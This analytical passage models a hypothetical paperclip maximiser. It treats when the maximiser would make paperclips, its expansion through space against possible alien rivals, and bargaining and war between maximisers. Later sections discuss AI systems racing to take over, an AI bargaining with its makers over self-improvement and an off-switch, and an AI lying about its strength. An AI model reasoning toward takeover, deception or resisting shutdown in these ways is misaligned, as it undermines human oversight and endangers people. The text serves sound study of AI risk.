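If resources grow exponentially at a rate g, expected output is proportional to exp((g − h)T). A maximiser whose resources grow at 5 per cent a year under a 6 per cent hazard rate should make its paperclips immediately. If the hazard rate is only 1 per cent, waiting a century multiplies expected output by about 55, and waiting two centuries multiplies it by about 3,000. At that rate, waiting longer always raises expected output, so once again there is no best plan.

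The philosopher John Pollock described the same problem with a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves every day. If you will live forever, it is always better to wait another day before drinking it, but if you always wait, you never drink it. Mercator's reply shows that never drinking it is the worst choice, but gives no way to choose a day. Someone who opens the bottle after a thousand years does much better than someone who never opens it, even though waiting another day would have been better still.

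A maximiser could commit to a very late date for making its paperclips. It could also make some along the way. Suppose it uses a fifth of each year's growth for paperclips and reinvests the rest. Its resources then grow at 4 per cent a year instead of 5, still well above the 1 per cent hazard rate, so its expected output rises every year without limit and its expected total over all time is infinite. Many other plans also have an infinite expected total, so the rule of choosing the action with the highest expected utility can't identify the best of them. In particular, the rule doesn't require the maximiser to postpone everything.

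These huge expected totals come from very unlikely events. After 1,000 years at a hazard rate of 1 per cent, only about one maximiser in 22,000 would have survived. The longer a maximiser plans to wait, the more likely it is to end up with nothing. It accepts this because it values each paperclip as much as the last. The LessWrong wiki entry on the paperclip maximiser defines its utility as linear in the number of paperclips and in how long each one lasts.

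An agent that cared less about each additional paperclip could settle on a date. Suppose it valued every doubling of its resources equally, and valued being destroyed the same as its starting position. If its resources grew exponentially, its expected utility from waiting T years would be proportional to T × exp(−hT), where h is the annual hazard rate. This is largest when T is 1/h, so at a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year the agent would wait 100 years, whatever its rate of growth.

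### When resources grow with the volume of space

Exponential growth can't continue for ever. Once the maximiser is expanding through space at a steady speed, the volume within its reach grows as the cube of time, and so do its resources if matter is spread evenly. Expected output is then proportional to T³ × exp(−hT).

At time T, resources are growing at a proportional rate of 3/T a year. Waiting is worthwhile while that rate exceeds the hazard rate, h, so the best time to stop waiting is T = 3/h. At a hazard rate of one in a million a year, that is three million years away.

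| Date of conversion | Chance of surviving until then | Expected output, compared with the best date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 37% | 27% |
| 2 million years | 14% | 81% |
| 3 million years | 5% | 100% |
| 4 million years | 2% | 87% |
| 6 million years | 0.2% | 40% |

Even in this case the maximiser chooses a date that it has only about a 5 per cent chance of reaching. The date is 3/h, where h is the hazard rate, so the chance of surviving until then is exp(−3) whatever the value of h. If the hazard rate were a tenth as high, the maximiser would wait ten times as long, so a safer universe would go without paperclips for longer.

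All this assumes that the maximiser converts everything at once, which it may have no reason to do. If the speed of its spacecraft limits its growth, and it has plenty of material to build more, it can turn the resources in the middle of the sphere into paperclips without slowing its expansion. If it converted each new region on arrival and the paperclips outlasted it, its expected output would be about 4.5 times as high as if it converted everything at once on the best date. Postponing production is only worthwhile for resources that could help the maximiser grow or defend itself.

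The best time to convert also depends on whether the danger stays constant. If defence improves fast enough, the chance of surviving for ever may be well above zero. For example, a hazard rate that starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every century leaves about a 24 per cent chance of never being destroyed. Each further year of waiting then carries less risk while resources keep growing, so there is again no best date for a single conversion.

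Uncertainty about the hazard rate also favours waiting longer. Suppose the maximiser thinks the rate is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in a million a year. If it knew the rate was one in 10,000, it would convert its resources into paperclips after 30,000 years. But if the rate is one in a million, waiting about three million years would let it gather about a million times more. It therefore aims for a date close to that, even though it will almost certainly be gone by then if the higher rate is correct.

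If the maximiser can't rule out any hazard rate, however small, there may be no best date to stop waiting. Suppose its estimate of the rate averages one in a million but follows an exponential distribution, which makes low rates the most likely. Its chance of surviving T years is then 1/(1 + T/1,000,000), or 25 per cent after three million years. This chance falls much more slowly than resources grow, so waiting always looks better. Here ignorance does support DL's conclusion, but for the opposite reason. The maximiser keeps waiting because the universe might be very safe, which is when waiting is most worthwhile.

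A limit on resources eventually ends the postponement. Once the maximiser has gathered everything it can reach, it gains nothing by waiting, unless the same resources would make more paperclips later, as they might in a colder universe. If the paperclips are safer than the maximiser, any remaining danger is then a reason to make them at once.

### Whether the paperclips outlast the maximiser

Whether threats would stop the maximiser depends largely on whether its paperclips would survive its defeat. The nail-maker would melt them down. A rival with plenty of steel might leave them alone, especially if they were scattered over a wide area. If the paperclips would survive, making them early secures some of what the maximiser values even if a rival later defeats it. If the rival would melt them down, they are only a supply of steel that the maximiser has to guard.

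Whether threats would stop a maximiser also depends on what it counts. People often describe it as wanting as many paperclips as possible, which could mean the number that exist at the end. Under the LessWrong wiki's definition and Mercator's formula, a paperclip that lasts 200 years is worth twice as much as one that lasts 100.

The machine that takes five steps shows how these differences interact. Suppose the hazard rate is 10 per cent per step and the agent cares about the next ten steps. The agent can make 1,000 paperclips now or expect 1,500 from the machine. If the machine survives, its paperclips exist from the sixth step onwards. A paperclip-step is one paperclip lasting one step.

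| What the agent counts | What a rival's victory destroys | Make paperclips now | Build the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips after ten steps | Only the agent and its machine | 1,000 | 886 |
| Paperclips after ten steps | The paperclips too | 349 | 523 |
| Paperclip-steps | Only the agent and its machine | 10,000 | 4,429 |
| Paperclip-steps | The paperclips too | 5,862 | 3,264 |

The agent prefers the machine only if it counts the paperclips that exist at the end and a victorious rival would destroy them. It then has to survive all ten steps under either plan, so it loses nothing by making the paperclips late. A maximiser with this goal and these rivals would put everything into growth and defence and postpone production until as near the end as it could, even at a high hazard rate. If the universe had no end, it would have no final moment to wait for, and a hazard rate that never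 fell would eventually reduce the final number to zero under every plan. To avoid that, it would need defences good enough to give it a real chance of surviving for ever.

If the maximiser counts how long paperclips last, it loses value every year it has none. This gives it a reason to start early that an agent interested only in the final number doesn't have, though it may still delay if its resources are growing fast enough. If the hazard rate h is constant and the paperclips would perish with the maximiser, the best date for a single conversion in the expanding sphere is still 3/h, because the paperclips last equally long on average whenever it makes them.

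Such a maximiser would, however, spend more on defence. Surviving longer lets it make more paperclips and also keep the existing ones intact for longer, so its expected total is proportional to (1 − d)/h² instead of (1 − d)/h. The best share for defence rises from 44 to 63 per cent in the example with weak defence, and from 90 to 95 per cent with strong defence.

### What is left of the argument

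DL is wrong that a rational maximiser would never make a paperclip. But a maximiser could reasonably spend nearly everything on growth and defence for a very long time first. It would do so if its defences lasted and kept improving, if its resources grew faster than the danger, or if it cared only about the final number of paperclips and its rivals would destroy any it made early. It would make paperclips sooner if they were likely to outlast it, if it valued how long they lasted, or if it faced dangers it could do nothing about.

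DL's description fits an agent with a modest goal better than it fits a maximiser. An agent that wants 32 paperclips can make them on the first day. If it wants to keep them for ever, it may then put all its resources into defending them, because it has no other use for those resources.

DL also expects the same behaviour from every intelligent agent, whatever its goal. But the agents in these examples all want paperclips, and they still differ in how much they defend and when they produce. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* similarly argues that we can't predict much about an agent's pursuit of power without substantive information about its final goals, unless the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power.

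Whether a maximiser plans to prepare for ever or for three million years may make little difference to its neighbours. Apart from a few early paperclips, it would spend its first million years gathering resources and building defences in both cases, and they would have the same reasons to worry about what it took from them.

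## Expanding through space when other agents may exist

A maximiser that gathers resources for a million years will have to look for them beyond its own planetary system. Its reach is limited because nothing travels faster than light and the expansion of the universe is accelerating. As a result, we can see galaxies that no spacecraft launched today could ever reach. In roughly 100 billion years, each gravitationally bound group of galaxies will have permanently lost contact with all the others.

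### How far probes could go

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated how much energy it would take to send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart and turn about half of it into mirrors in orbit around the Sun. The first mirrors power the mining that supplies material for the next, so the work speeds up and takes about 31 years. The mirrors then power electromagnetic guns, which fire probes straight at their target galaxies. Each probe needs a rocket only to slow down. When it arrives, the small copying machine it carries builds more probes from local material and sends them to the other stars in that galaxy.

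The energy required depends mostly on the weight of the self-copying machine. Armstrong and Sandberg assume 30 grams, partly because an acorn weighing about a gram can grow into a large solar-powered tree that makes more acorns. Their upper limit of 500 tonnes comes from a cautious 1980 design. The table shows how long the launches would take up all the power the mirrors collect.

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Rocket for slowing down | Galaxies within reach | Time with a 30-gram machine | Time with a 500-tonne machine |
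|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | Fusion | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | Antimatter | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Even 11,400 years is very short compared with the billions of years the journeys take. If the technology works, an agent that controls one star can therefore start settling most of the galaxies it could ever reach.

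Dust is the main uncertainty. At 99 per cent of light speed, a tiny grain could destroy a probe, and getting one probe to the most distant galaxies would require launching about 31. The number of launches needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as many dangerous grains would raise it to about 700 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that travel beyond our local group of galaxies would then become difficult.

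A maximiser with no rivals would lose little by starting late. Each year of delay shortens its reach by at most about one light year, which puts roughly one of the 4.1 billion reachable galaxies out of range. A delay could matter much more if another agent were heading for the same galaxies.

### How likely other civilisations are

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the huge number of places where intelligent life could arise and the lack of any sign of it. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the conflict comes from a mistake in handling uncertainty. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying best guesses for several factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins.

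"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example that multiplies nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If we use the middle value, 0.1, for all of them, we get one civilisation per billion stars. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilisations, and there is practically no chance that it is empty. If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21 per cent of the time, because a few low draws make the product tiny.

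The real uncertainty is far greater. Sandberg and colleagues think estimates of how readily life begins could reasonably span 200 orders of magnitude. They calculated the probability that we are alone, then updated it on various kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Alone in our galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation found around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
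| No civilisation found using most of a galaxy's starlight, in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row matters most to a maximiser because it concerns agents that expand. It relies on the assumption that civilisations can settle other stars permanently, an ability that would also make them dangerous rivals.

A maximiser would be unwise to plan for the average number of civilisations, because most of the probability is divided between universes with a great many and universes with hardly any. Before any updating, the mean number of detectable civilisations in a galaxy like ours is 27 million, but the median is 0.32.

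These estimates concern civilisations that exist now, but a rival could arise later. We also see a galaxy a billion light years away as it was a billion years ago, so we would not know about an agent that started expanding there more recently.

### When expanding civilisations would meet

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, modelled civilisations that they call "grabby". A grabby civilisation spreads in every direction at a constant speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and keeps that space unless another grabby civilisation takes it. None arises in space that another already controls. The model has three parameters:

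- **How the chance of a civilisation arising grows with time.** Evolution may have to pass several hard steps, each of which would usually take far longer than a planet remains habitable. With n hard steps, the chance of completing them all within time T is proportional to T^n. From the timing of events in Earth's history, Hanson and colleagues take 6 as their middle estimate for the power and 3 to 12 as plausible. If it is 6, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely.
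- **How often grabby civilisations arise.** Hanson and colleagues estimate this by treating the present date as a typical one for such a civilisation to begin.
- **How fast they spread.** If they spread slowly, we would probably see huge altered regions in the sky. If they spread at nearly the speed of light, they would reach us soon after we could first see them, so a civilisation that still has its space to itself would probably see nobody. Hanson and colleagues infer a speed of more than half that of light.

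The model is meant to explain why humans seem to have appeared so early. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, so if advanced life must pass several hard steps to evolve, nearly all of it should appear after us. Grabby civilisations would limit how late new civilisations could appear, because once they had filled the universe, no empty space would remain for others to arise in.

Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that we could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. In a scenario with a power of 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, the chance of a meeting within 19 million years is 1 per cent. Each civilisation ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. That is at most a few per cent of the galaxies that a maximiser with no rivals could reach with probes travelling at 80 per cent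 of light speed.

The model's dates depend heavily on one observation, the date of our own appearance, and on the assumption that it is typical. We might also be less early than we seem if small, long-lived stars are bad places for life. Hanson and colleagues reply that this would require ruling out small stars almost entirely, not merely favouring larger ones.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the assumption that expansion is easy to see. If machines can spread without making large visible changes, an empty sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues had considered a similar case and said it would prevent them from estimating the speed of expansion, but that the rest of their model would hold as long as we would notice if we were inside a controlled region. In their model, halving the speed halves the distance between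 civilisations and leaves the time until they meet unchanged. If expansion is quiet, rivals could therefore be closer and slower, but a meeting would come no sooner. But if we couldn't recognise a controlled region from inside, a maximiser might start out in somebody else's territory.

The two approaches are compatible if we treat Hanson and colleagues' meeting dates as conditional on grabby civilisations existing. Sandberg and colleagues give a substantial probability that there are no other civilisations in the observable universe. A maximiser on Earth would need a plan that works well whether or not other civilisations exist.

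### Claiming territory first

Suppose two agents begin a billion light years apart and each expands at half the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, they meet in the middle after a billion years if they start together. If one starts 200 million years earlier, it claims 550 million light years of the distance between them. If it starts 2 billion years earlier, it reaches the other's home by the time the other begins. But a head start of a century would move the border by only 25 light years, so a maximiser would lose little territory by preparing for centuries if its only rivals are that far away.

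A maximiser that starts early could also prevent rivals from arising by occupying regions before they appear. With a power of 6, the chance that a civilisation has arisen in any given untouched region grows by about half over the next billion years.

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that even civilisations with no use for the universe have a reason to claim it. As in the security dilemma, each might be happy to leave the galaxies alone but fear that another will take them and use them against it. Since launching probes takes so few resources, they conclude that claiming everything first always minimises the risk. This conclusion seems too strong, because expansion could provoke an attack from a civilisation that would otherwise have done nothing.

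Timing matters much more if the rivals start from the same planet. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) considers two groups that start together and can see each other's plans. The richer group can send a faster probe to every target, so it gets everything. The poorer group's best hope is to surprise the richer one, for example by launching in secret or concentrating its energy on a few very fast probes.

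A civilization can start expanding immediately and still delay some of its launches. In one of Sandberg's examples, two groups race to a destination 200 light years away. One group has most of its planetary system's resources and arrives in 240 years. The other has less energy and would take 361 years if it left immediately. If it first gathers resources from nearby stars, it can travel faster and arrive in 214 years. It can win by gathering for between 7 and 40 years, since a shorter period would leave it too slow and a longer one would give its rival too great a lead.

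Waiting for better technology can be worthwhile for the same reason. A probe that travels a billion light years at 99 per cent of light speed arrives 9 million years later than one travelling at 99.9 per cent. If the expansion of the universe made no difference, it would be worth waiting up to 9 million years for the faster probe.

The chance of meeting others also affects which galaxies to claim first. Sandberg calculates that if an agent knows how common rivals are, it should concentrate on galaxies about as far away as the typical distance between rivals. Closer galaxies are fewer and will probably still be free later, while rivals will probably have taken the more distant ones before the agent's probes arrive. If the agent doesn't know how common rivals are, it should spread its effort over all the distances it can reach.

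Claiming territory early is most valuable when rivals are likely to arrive eventually and neither side can easily take what the other holds. Sandberg assumes that nobody can gain by invading, because a defender able to turn matter into energy could destroy its resources instead of giving them up. A claim would be worth little if a much stronger rival could take the territory. If the maximiser is alone, claiming territory early still lets it reach a few galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise put out of reach.

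### Staying hidden

The dark forest argument, named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, leads to the opposite conclusion. A civilisation can't be sure what distant civilisations want or how powerful they may become, and by the time it finds out, it may be too late to defend itself. The safest response is therefore to destroy any civilisation it detects. Because the others can reason the same way, they all try to avoid being detected.

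Even if the argument is right about the danger, a paperclip maximiser might still expand. Suppose hiding gives it a 90 per cent chance of keeping one galaxy, while expanding gives it a 1 per cent chance of keeping a million. If paperclips are proportional to galaxies, expanding yields 10,000 galaxies on average and hiding yields 0.9. The maximiser would hide only if its chance of surviving expansion were less than about one in a million. An agent that wanted only 32 paperclips would probably hide.

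An agent could expand through space and still stay hidden. Armstrong and Sandberg say that we probably wouldn't notice a single star surrounded by mirrors in a distant galaxy, and that probes would give off visible radiation only briefly as they slowed down. After reaching our galaxy, the probes could power the next launches from one star or from small collectors on a few planets. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that claiming the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly.

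Staying small doesn't protect an agent from a rival that sends a probe to every star. It helps only if rivals watch for signs of others and attack what they find, but don't otherwise spread. Our survival is some evidence that nobody nearby sends out probes to destroy young civilisations, because such probes would be so easy to put in every planetary system that they would rarely miss anyone.

The idea that all civilisations hide is also a weak explanation for why we see none. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* points out that if civilisations are common, an explanation that covers only 99 per cent of them still leaves many that we should be able to see.

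Hiding is therefore best for a weak agent that thinks a much stronger observer is nearby, and even then perhaps only for a while. If technology has limits, an older civilisation will eventually stop getting better at fighting, and a younger one can catch up in everything except territory. A single attack could destroy a new maximiser during the decades it takes to build its first mirrors and probes, so it might stay quiet until they are built and then expand.

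### Claiming widely and waiting

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggest that advanced civilisations may have claimed large regions of space and then gone to sleep until the universe is colder. They call this aestivation, the term for sleeping through a hot season.

A civilisation that wanted to do as much computing as possible would gather energy now and use it later, when space is colder. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero and will keep cooling for about 1.4 trillion years. By then, the same energy could erase about 10^30 times as many bits.

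An agent that could pause itself might not mind the wait, because it would experience no time while paused. It would also have a date to wake up, because the temperature eventually stops falling. It therefore wouldn't always gain by waiting longer, unlike the maximiser whose resources grow for ever.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that there is no reason to wait yet. Erasing information moves disorder from a computer's memory to somewhere else. The hypothesis assumes that the disorder has to go into the background radiation, but the universe today is full of hot and cold matter that could absorb it. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasure and put the disorder into the cold object. The number of bits the engine can erase depends on how far the matter is from a uniform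 temperature, and waiting doesn't increase that number.

Waiting becomes worthwhile only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up all the differences within it. Bennett and colleagues argue that, until then, the cooling of the universe is an additional reason to take control of matter. Even cold, inert matter is useful, because the civilisation can build containers from it to trap some of today's background radiation, then exploit the temperature difference once the universe has cooled.

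They add that the same reasoning applies to goals that involve arranging matter in particular ways, such as making works of art the size of galaxies. Making paperclips would be another such goal. A paperclip maximiser has even less to gain from a colder universe than a civilisation that wants to compute, because the cold wouldn't give it more iron. It might save energy on manufacture and repairs, but it couldn't make 10^30 times as many paperclips.

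The reply removes the main physical reason to leave resources unused, but a maximiser could still have the reasons for waiting from the previous section, such as putting growth or defence first. Claiming widely and waiting suits an agent that is unlikely to meet others or can hold its territory against them. Sandberg and colleagues accept that their hypothesis fails if civilisations can't reliably protect what they have claimed. Stored resources would also be an invader's preferred target.

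An agent that waited in this way might still harm its neighbours. Stars constantly radiate energy that it could have saved, so it would want to stop this waste. Sandberg and colleagues predict that we should see signs of something suppressing the waste if the hypothesis is true.

### How a race wastes what the agents are racing for

Suppose a maximiser and a nail-maker race for a galaxy worth 100 units of resources to either of them. Each has an even chance of arriving first. If only one of them spends 20 units on extra speed, it is certain to win, so each spends 20 units. Their chances are still even, so each now expects to gain 30 units instead of 50.

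The waste could be much greater if many independent colonies take part. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of an unclaimed star, so the first to arrive gets it. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds" towards other stars.

Suppose a colony could send out enough seeds for ten of them to survive. It could instead launch fewer seeds sooner, or faster ones that were less likely to survive. As long as more than one survived on average, its descendants would still multiply, and they would take the free stars at the frontier before slower colonies could. Other colonies could then outpace them in the same way. This continues until each frontier colony founds only one new colony on average, with all its growth going to replace what is lost on the way.

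Colonies may also devote enormous resources to protecting the seeds they send out. If only one seed in a trillion survives a journey, halving the danger per light year raises that to one in a million. A colony would be willing to use up to a million times as many resources on each seed to achieve this.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. The colonies use whatever supports rapid growth and ignore resources that take longer to exploit, which might include most starlight. Those that fall behind try to catch up instead of settling down. Any colony that stopped to make paperclips would fall behind, so only colonies that made none would stay at the frontier.

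These conclusions require many generations of colonies that differ from one another and act independently. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that their plan reaches almost every star in two or three launches, which leaves little time for selection. Hanson (2008) also says that how our descendants treat their surroundings depends on how well they coordinate. If a maximiser's colonies kept its goal (a later section asks whether they would), it could forbid them to race each other.

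An agent might still have to race a rival, but Sandberg calculates that this needn't use much of its resources. The energy available grows with the cube of the distance over which the agent gathers resources, and dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can usefully go. Even to launch probes so fast that background radiation would turn into matter and antimatter around them, the agent would have to gather resources from a region only 464 times as wide as it would need for probes at 87 per cent of light speed. That region is still tiny compared with the space the agent could claim.

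The exception is when both sides have reached the speed limit. Neither can then win by going faster, but each can launch more probes in the hope that one gets through first, and could use up any amount of resources this way. So a race between two well-coordinated agents could use few resources or a ruinous amount, depending on how much they are willing to gamble.

### How expansion changes the danger

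In the earlier examples, the hazard rate didn't depend on how much territory the maximiser had. But if rivals are scattered evenly through space and stay where they are, a sphere with twice the radius contains eight times as many. The maximiser also meets new rivals more often as it grows, because its frontier covers a larger area.

This changes the best time to turn everything into paperclips. Suppose every encounter is fatal, and let m be the number of rivals the maximiser would expect to have met by the time its territory reaches a given size. Its chance of having met none is exp(−m). Since m is proportional to its territory, its expected output is proportional to m × exp(−m), which is largest when m is 1. It therefore converts its resources when its chance of having survived that long is 37 per cent, compared with 5 per cent when the hazard rate was fixed.

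A larger territory is also easier to see, and its light reaches distant observers before the frontier does. If the maximiser expands at half the speed of light and makes visible changes from the start, an observer a billion light years away has a billion years' warning. At 80 per cent of light speed the warning is 250 million years, and at 99 per cent it is about 10 million. Expanding faster therefore gives rivals less time to prepare, although 10 million years is still long enough to build many defences.

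Expansion makes the maximiser less vulnerable to a single disaster, such as a nearby supernova, and stops new rivals from arising in the space it occupies. Any existing rivals that are also expanding will find the maximiser whether or not it grows, and it will be weaker then if it has stayed small. Expansion adds danger mainly by bringing the maximiser into contact with powerful agents that would otherwise have stayed in their own region and left it alone. If the maximiser detected them in time, it could send its probes elsewhere.

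## Fighting, trading and merging when two maximisers meet

Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser of similar strength meet, and each wants all 100 units of steel within their reach. They still have a reason not to fight, because a war would destroy some of the steel.

### A bargain that both prefer to war

Fearon set out the standard model of this choice in 1995, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies it to AI systems in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* In the model, war is a lottery whose winner takes whatever is left. If two maximisers are contesting 100 units, each has an even chance of winning, and war would destroy 20 units, then each expects 0.5 × 80 = 40 units from fighting. A peaceful division keeps all 100, so any split between 40:60 and 60:40 gives both more than they expect from war.

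More generally, let p be the paperclip maximiser's chance of winning and d the share of the steel that war would destroy. Both agents prefer peace if the paperclip maximiser's share, x, satisfies

p(1 − d) < x < 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

The width of this range is always d, the destructiveness of war, so the odds of winning determine only where the range lies. If the paperclip maximiser had a 70 per cent chance of winning, for example, the range would run from 56 to 76 units.

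How well the agents could fight matters more than what they already hold. If the two are evenly matched but the paperclip maximiser holds only 30 units, it expects to gain 10 by going to war. The staple maximiser is better off handing over slightly more than 10 units than fighting.

### Why the bargain can fail

The range of divisions that both agents prefer to war disappears if they are too optimistic about winning. If war would destroy 20 of the 100 units and each agent thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 56 units from war, and no division can give both that much. With the same losses, no division satisfies both agents whenever their estimates add up to more than 125 per cent.

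The agents could try to settle the disagreement by comparing what they know, but a weak agent gains by pretending to be strong. Suppose the paperclip maximiser can make one final offer. It doesn't know whether the staple maximiser is strong, with a 50 per cent chance of winning, or weak, with a 20 per cent chance. A strong rival would accept 40 units, and a weak one would accept 16.

Offering 40 guarantees peace and leaves the paperclip maximiser with 60. Offering 16 leaves it with 84 if the rival is weak, but starts a war worth 40 to it if the rival is strong. The low offer is better on average if the chance that the rival is weak is more than about 45 per cent. A rational maximiser may therefore knowingly risk a war that both sides would rather avoid.

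Agents can also have good reasons not to be open about their strength. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and only raids the fields if it can't tell which it faces. If everyone knows that the AI never lies, it will announce that a strong castle is strong, so its silence reveals a weak one. It then loses the castle half the time, which is an average loss of 50 units if the castle is worth 100. If everyone knows that it might lie, the attacker always raids the fields, and the AI loses only 20 units.

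Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree about who would win a war between them. Test scores don't translate into odds of victory, there have been no such wars to learn from, and many people may not take an AI seriously as an opponent. If humans were certain of winning a war that destroyed 20 per cent of the total, no bargain would be possible with an AI that put its own chances of winning above 25 per cent. Two maximisers with mature technology might agree more closely, since both would understand the physics of the weapons, but each could still hide how many weapons it had.

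Even agents that agree about everything may fight if their relative strength is about to change. Suppose 100 units of steel are available today and 900 more will arrive later. The maximisers are evenly matched now, but the staple maximiser is improving faster and will have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war by the time the 900 units arrive. A war today would decide who gets all the steel and destroy 20 per cent of it, so each agent expects 0.5 × 800 = 400 units from fighting now.

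If the paperclip maximiser waits, a war over the later steel will be worth only 0.1 × 720 = 72 units to it. Even if it gets all of today's steel and the best terms its rival would later accept, it ends up with 352 units, so it attacks now. Both agents would do better if the staple maximiser could reliably promise half of the later steel, but once it was stronger it would have no reason to keep the promise.

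Goldstein thinks this problem could be severe with AI systems, because they may become much stronger as they get more data and computing power, gain new abilities suddenly, or improve themselves. A fast change leaves the declining side little time to arm, find allies or reach an agreement. Some bargains would themselves change the balance of power. If an AI and its makers negotiate over whether it may improve itself, or whether they may keep an off-switch, any concession strengthens the other side in the next negotiation.

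Two AI systems that are both preparing to take over can put each other under similar pressure. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, points out that each has reason to act when its chance of success is highest, even if that chance is low. If a system has a 10 per cent chance today and expects it to fall to 5 per cent as its rival prepares, waiting makes its position worse. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many fairly weak systems attack in turn for this reason and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

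This danger should shrink as two agents approach the limits of technology, because neither can then expect the other to advance suddenly. New AI systems on the same planet may therefore find it harder to avoid conflict than two old maximisers that meet between galaxies.

Fearon's model also allows for stakes that the agents can't divide, such as a unique strategic site that might be worth little if split. The maximisers could toss a coin for it, which would give each an expected 50 per cent of its value instead of the 40 per cent they expect from war. But the loser of the toss would have nothing and could still expect 40 per cent from fighting. The toss prevents war only if both can commit to accepting the result, or if the winner can compensate the loser with something divisible, such as steel.

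If war breaks out, both sides may still want to limit it. Goldstein gives an example in which each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

People often coordinate limits on fighting around conspicuous boundaries, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein worries that an AI might have no cities or civilians of its own to make the restraint mutual. Two maximisers would at least resemble each other, and the empty space between galaxies could serve as a boundary between them.

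### What favours attack or defence

How an agent prepares for war affects both its odds of winning and how much the war destroys. Omohundro suggested that a defender could arrange its matter so that seizing it would use up more than it yielded. Suppose an attacker must use 30 units of resources to capture a store of 100. If the defender ensures that only 20 usable units survive its defeat, the attacker wins but ends up with 10 fewer units than it started with. This deters an attacker that wants the resources, but it may not deter one that wants to remove a future threat.

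Distance may also help the defender. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, considers a war between two agents that each control a whole galaxy, one in the Milky Way and the other in Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Both have developed every technology that known physics allows. Millidge, who isn't a physicist, compares three kinds of weapon:

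- **Lasers** give no warning, because nothing can arrive before the light does. A beam that combined 10^35 watts from stars all over a galaxy could break up the Earth in about a thousandth of a second. But the attacker would be aiming with information that was 5 million years out of date when the beam arrived. It could hit stars and planets, whose orbits are predictable, but would probably miss anything that kept changing course.
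- **Projectiles** travelling at 90 per cent of light speed can steer towards moving targets. A defender that saw the launch would have more than 250,000 years to prepare. It wouldn't have to destroy the projectile, since a laser could blind its sensors and push it slightly off course, using far less energy than the launch did.
- **Invasion ships** have to slow down at their destination. Their engines would then be visible for thousands of years, and they would have to fight an opponent with all its industry close at hand.

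The defender has an advantage only if it has prepared. Millidge recommends taking the hydrogen out of stars and spreading it among billions of small habitats on irregular orbits, even though this uses energy less efficiently than building around stars. An agent that has just settled its galaxy, with everything still in predictable places, would be much easier to destroy.

In a 2026 talk based on Millidge's essay, Rob Wiblin concludes that a paperclip maximiser would end up with more paperclips by converting and defending its own galaxy than by invading others. If so, whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, which strengthens the case for claiming territory early.

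*SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an online critique of Millidge, includes among its major objections that diffraction would unavoidably spread the laser beams. Infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre, sent from mirrors spanning 5,000 kilometres, would form a beam nearly 5 million kilometres wide by the time it reached Andromeda, more than three times the width of the Sun. To hit a target 500 kilometres wide, the mirrors would have to span about a third of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Diffraction probably strengthens Millidge's conclusion, because the defender fires its own lasers over much shorter distances.

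A large difference in resources can overcome a defender's advantage. Suppose one unit of defence can stop ten units of attack. That would protect two equal agents from each other. But in the model of grabby civilisations, some end up with 300 times as many galaxies as others, so the largest could overwhelm the smallest if it could bring enough of its strength to their border.

The advantage may also shift to the attacker at short range. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that conflict in space favours whichever side takes the initiative, so states have to defend themselves by counter-attacking immediately. Rivals around one planet wouldn't have the thousands of years of warning that Millidge's defender relies on.

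An advantage in striking first can eliminate the bargaining range even between equals. If whoever attacks first has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and war destroys 20 per cent of the total, each maximiser expects a surprise attack to yield 56 per cent of the original total, so neither would accept half. Kleitz thinks deterrence and arms control could still prevent war.

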